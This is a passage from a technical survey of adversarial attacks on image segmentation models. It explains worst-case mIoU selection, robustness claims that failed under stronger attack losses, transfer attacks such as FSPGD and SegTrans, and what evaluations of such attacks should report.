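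Every attack in SEA needs gradients, so SEA may overestimate the robustness of defences that hide or distort them, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAttack, the usual test suite for image classifiers, includes a gradient-free attack to catch such defences. An evaluator could add a label-only search to SEA, such as the Discrete Linear Attack. If this search does more damage than the gradient attacks, the gradients are misleading.

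### Choosing the worst result for each image

Choosing the worst result is simple for pixel accuracy. Average accuracy is a sum over images, so picking the attack with the lowest accuracy on each image gives the lowest average these attacks can achieve.

The mIoU is harder because it pools the pixel counts of all images. Suppose a test set has two images of 100 pixels each. The first has 50 road pixels and 50 car pixels, and the second has 98 road and 2 car pixels. On the second image, one attack makes the model miss both car pixels, and another makes it label five road pixels as car.

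| Attack on the second image | mIoU of that image alone | Pooled mIoU if the first image is all correct | Pooled mIoU if the model labels every car pixel in the first image as road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses both car pixels | 0.490 | 0.974 | 0.370 |
| Adds five false car pixels | 0.617 | 0.939 | 0.379 |

For example, if the first image has no errors and the second has five false car pixels, the car IoU is 52/57 = 0.912 and the road IoU is 143/148 = 0.966, which gives a mean of 0.939.

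Judged by the second image alone, missing the two car pixels is worse than adding five false ones because it reduces the car IoU to zero. When the counts are pooled, the five false pixels do more damage because the two missed pixels are a small part of the 52 car pixels. But if the model has already missed every car pixel in the first image, missing the two in the second is worse again because they are the only ones left. Which error is worse in one image therefore depends on the results for the others. By accuracy, five wrong pixels are always worse than two.

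With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC, there are about 10⁶⁹¹ combinations. Croce and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

1. Start with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU on the whole test set, and use its result for every image.
2. Put the images in random order.
3. For each image, switch to another attack's result if that lowers the pooled mIoU.
4. Repeat from step 2 until a full round brings no improvement.

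The search usually takes five to ten rounds. It is fast because it uses only each attack's pixel counts for each image and doesn't rerun the model. It may stop at a local optimum, so the true worst mIoU for these attacks could be slightly lower than reported.

### Robustness claims that fell

The first attacks on segmentation models maximised the average cross-entropy. According to Matyasko and colleagues, the results led to a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

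DDC-AT is the clearest case of a defence that failed under better attack losses. Matyasko and colleagues attacked two PSPNets on Pascal VOC. The table shows the percentage of pixels that stayed correct, and for each model only the loss differs between columns.

| Budget | Ordinary training, cross-entropy | Ordinary training, masked cross-entropy | DDC-AT, cross-entropy | DDC-AT, masked cross-entropy |
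|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 48.1 | 32.5 | 72.3 | 67.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1 | 4.2 | 46.5 | 27.7 |
| 1/255 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 22.7 | 2.4 |

At 1/255, attacking DDC-AT with cross-entropy leaves nearly a quarter of the pixels correct, but masked cross-entropy leaves almost none. DDC-AT does help against the smallest perturbations, doubling the share of correct pixels. At 8/255, a common budget in this literature, SEA reduces both accuracy and mIoU to zero. Croce and colleagues call the model "completely non-robust", which is true at that budget.

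They found a similar problem in an ADE20K model they had trained themselves with only two attack steps per example. At 1/255, CosPGD left 18.3% of its pixels correct, SegPGD 9.9% and SEA 0.8%. This comparison isolates the effect of the loss less well because SEA also uses a better optimiser.

Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet with SegPGD and reported an mIoU of 17.0% under a 100-step SegPGD attack at 8/255. Croce and colleagues suspect that this figure is too high, but they could not run SEA on the model because it is not public.

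Other claims have held up so far. The robust Pascal VOC model, which Croce and colleagues trained from an already robust image classifier, classified 71.7% of pixels correctly under SEA at 8/255. Two years later, the combined Tsallis attacks reduced this only to 71.2%. At 12/255, accuracy was 27.2% under the Tsallis attacks and 28.1% under SEA. This agreement is good evidence for the estimate, although both groups used the same gradient-based optimiser and could have missed the same weakness.

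Papers from 2025 and 2026 don't follow a common standard for testing segmentation models. Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses over 300 steps, but Song and colleagues tested EroSeg-trained models only with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 10- and 20-step PGD. No benchmark appears to require SEA or a similar suite, so readers have to check how each robustness figure was measured.

### Transfer to other models

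The loss that works best against a stand-in model may not work best against the intended victim. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) compared several attacks on Cityscapes. The table shows the mIoU remaining after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Stand-in | Tested on | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
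| FCN | FCN itself | 1.97 | 2.02 | 2.63 |
| FCN | Segformer | 33.96 | 36.65 | 35.30 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | The same model | 0.81 | 1.08 | 0.64 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 15.02 | 18.02 | 20.31 |
| Segformer | Segformer itself | 1.85 | 3.20 | 1.70 |
| Segformer | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 35.22 | 36.09 | 34.30 |

With FCN as the stand-in, plain PGD did more damage than the two attacks designed for segmentation, both to FCN and to the Segformer, so the strongest attack was the same on both models. In the DeepLabV3 rows, the order reversed, and CosPGD was the strongest attack on the stand-in but the weakest on the larger DeepLabV3. This reversal is not a general rule, because with Segformer as the stand-in, CosPGD was slightly better on both the stand-in and the target.

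Changing the optimiser helped more than changing the loss. PGD with momentum, which averages the gradient over past steps, left the Segformer at 27.81% when FCN was the stand-in. Extra steps are very useful in white-box tests but did little for transfer. In tests by Liu and colleagues on image classifiers, PGD fooled ten other models 13.4% of the time on average with 10 steps and 13.7% with 40.

*FSPGD* reports a sharper reversal on Pascal VOC. The stand-in model was a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder, and the victim was a DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-101 encoder. All attacks used 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

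| Attack | mIoU of the stand-in | mIoU of the victim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 82.9 |
| PGD | 7.7 | 59.4 |
| SegPGD | 5.4 | 59.0 |
| CosPGD | 1.8 | 64.4 |
| RP-PGD | 0.4 | 70.0 |
| PGD-type attack with random resizing | 6.4 | 35.3 |
| FSPGD | 3.4 | 16.8 |

RP-PGD, a recent segmentation attack, almost completely destroyed the stand-in's output but transferred worst, likely because an attack that raises the loss on one network very efficiently also exploits peculiarities that other networks don't share.

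FSPGD computes its loss from the features in a middle layer, which form a vector for each location in the image, and does not use the model's output or the correct labels. The first part of the loss pushes each vector away from its direction in the original image. The second part takes pairs of locations with similar vectors, such as points on two cars, and makes their vectors less alike. The attack starts with the second part and gradually shifts weight to the first. A fixed, equal mix of the two did no better than the first part alone.

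The FSPGD loss transferred best, although it has no direct connection to the mIoU. For transfer, following the task loss closely on the stand-in model seems to matter less than damaging features that other models also use. The effect is weaker across different architectures. When attacks were transferred from a PSPNet to a SegFormer on Cityscapes, FSPGD lowered the mIoU from 60.6% to 41.3%, while PGD lowered it to 48.9%.

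Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, kept cross-entropy as the loss and changed the input. At each step, their attack computes gradients on several copies of the image, each blacked out except for some random rectangles. On Pascal VOC with FCN as the stand-in, SegTrans lowered the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ by 62.6 points, compared with 41.3 for SegPGD, 39.2 for CosPGD and 37.9 for PGD. Across twelve settings, SegTrans gained an average of 8.55 points over EBAD, which attacks several stand-ins at once.

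The attacks had the same limit of 8 per pixel value, but their perturbations differed in size. Song and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30.6 decibels for SegTrans and 37.8 for PGD, which correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 7.5 and 3.3. PGD therefore used less than half of the allowed change. It may have needed more or larger steps, and part of SegTrans's advantage could come from PGD's smaller perturbations. Size can't explain the whole advantage, because EBAD's perturbations were about as small as PGD's and transferred much better.

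Transfer attacks are also a poor test of robustness. *FSPGD* reports that the mIoU of a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT fell only from 74.0% to 66.1% under the most damaging transfer attack. A white-box attack with a suitable loss reduces the mIoU of such a model to zero at the same perturbation budget.

### What to report

A report of an attack on a structured predictor should state:

- the task loss, whether it pools counts over the dataset, and whether it includes background pixels, which many evaluations leave out although an attacker can change them too;
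- the exact surrogate, with the rule for choosing the alternative output, the noise scale and any weights held constant in the gradient;
- the norm and size of the budget, and how much of it the perturbations used;
- the optimiser, step size, number of steps and restarts, and the data used to tune them;
- the surrogate and task loss over the steps, and the task loss at larger budgets;
- the result of each loss under the same optimiser, the combined worst case with its selection rule, and the variation between random seeds;
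- for transfer, the results on both the stand-in and the victim, and whether the two share an encoder;
- where to find the model and code, so that others can repeat the test with a stronger loss.
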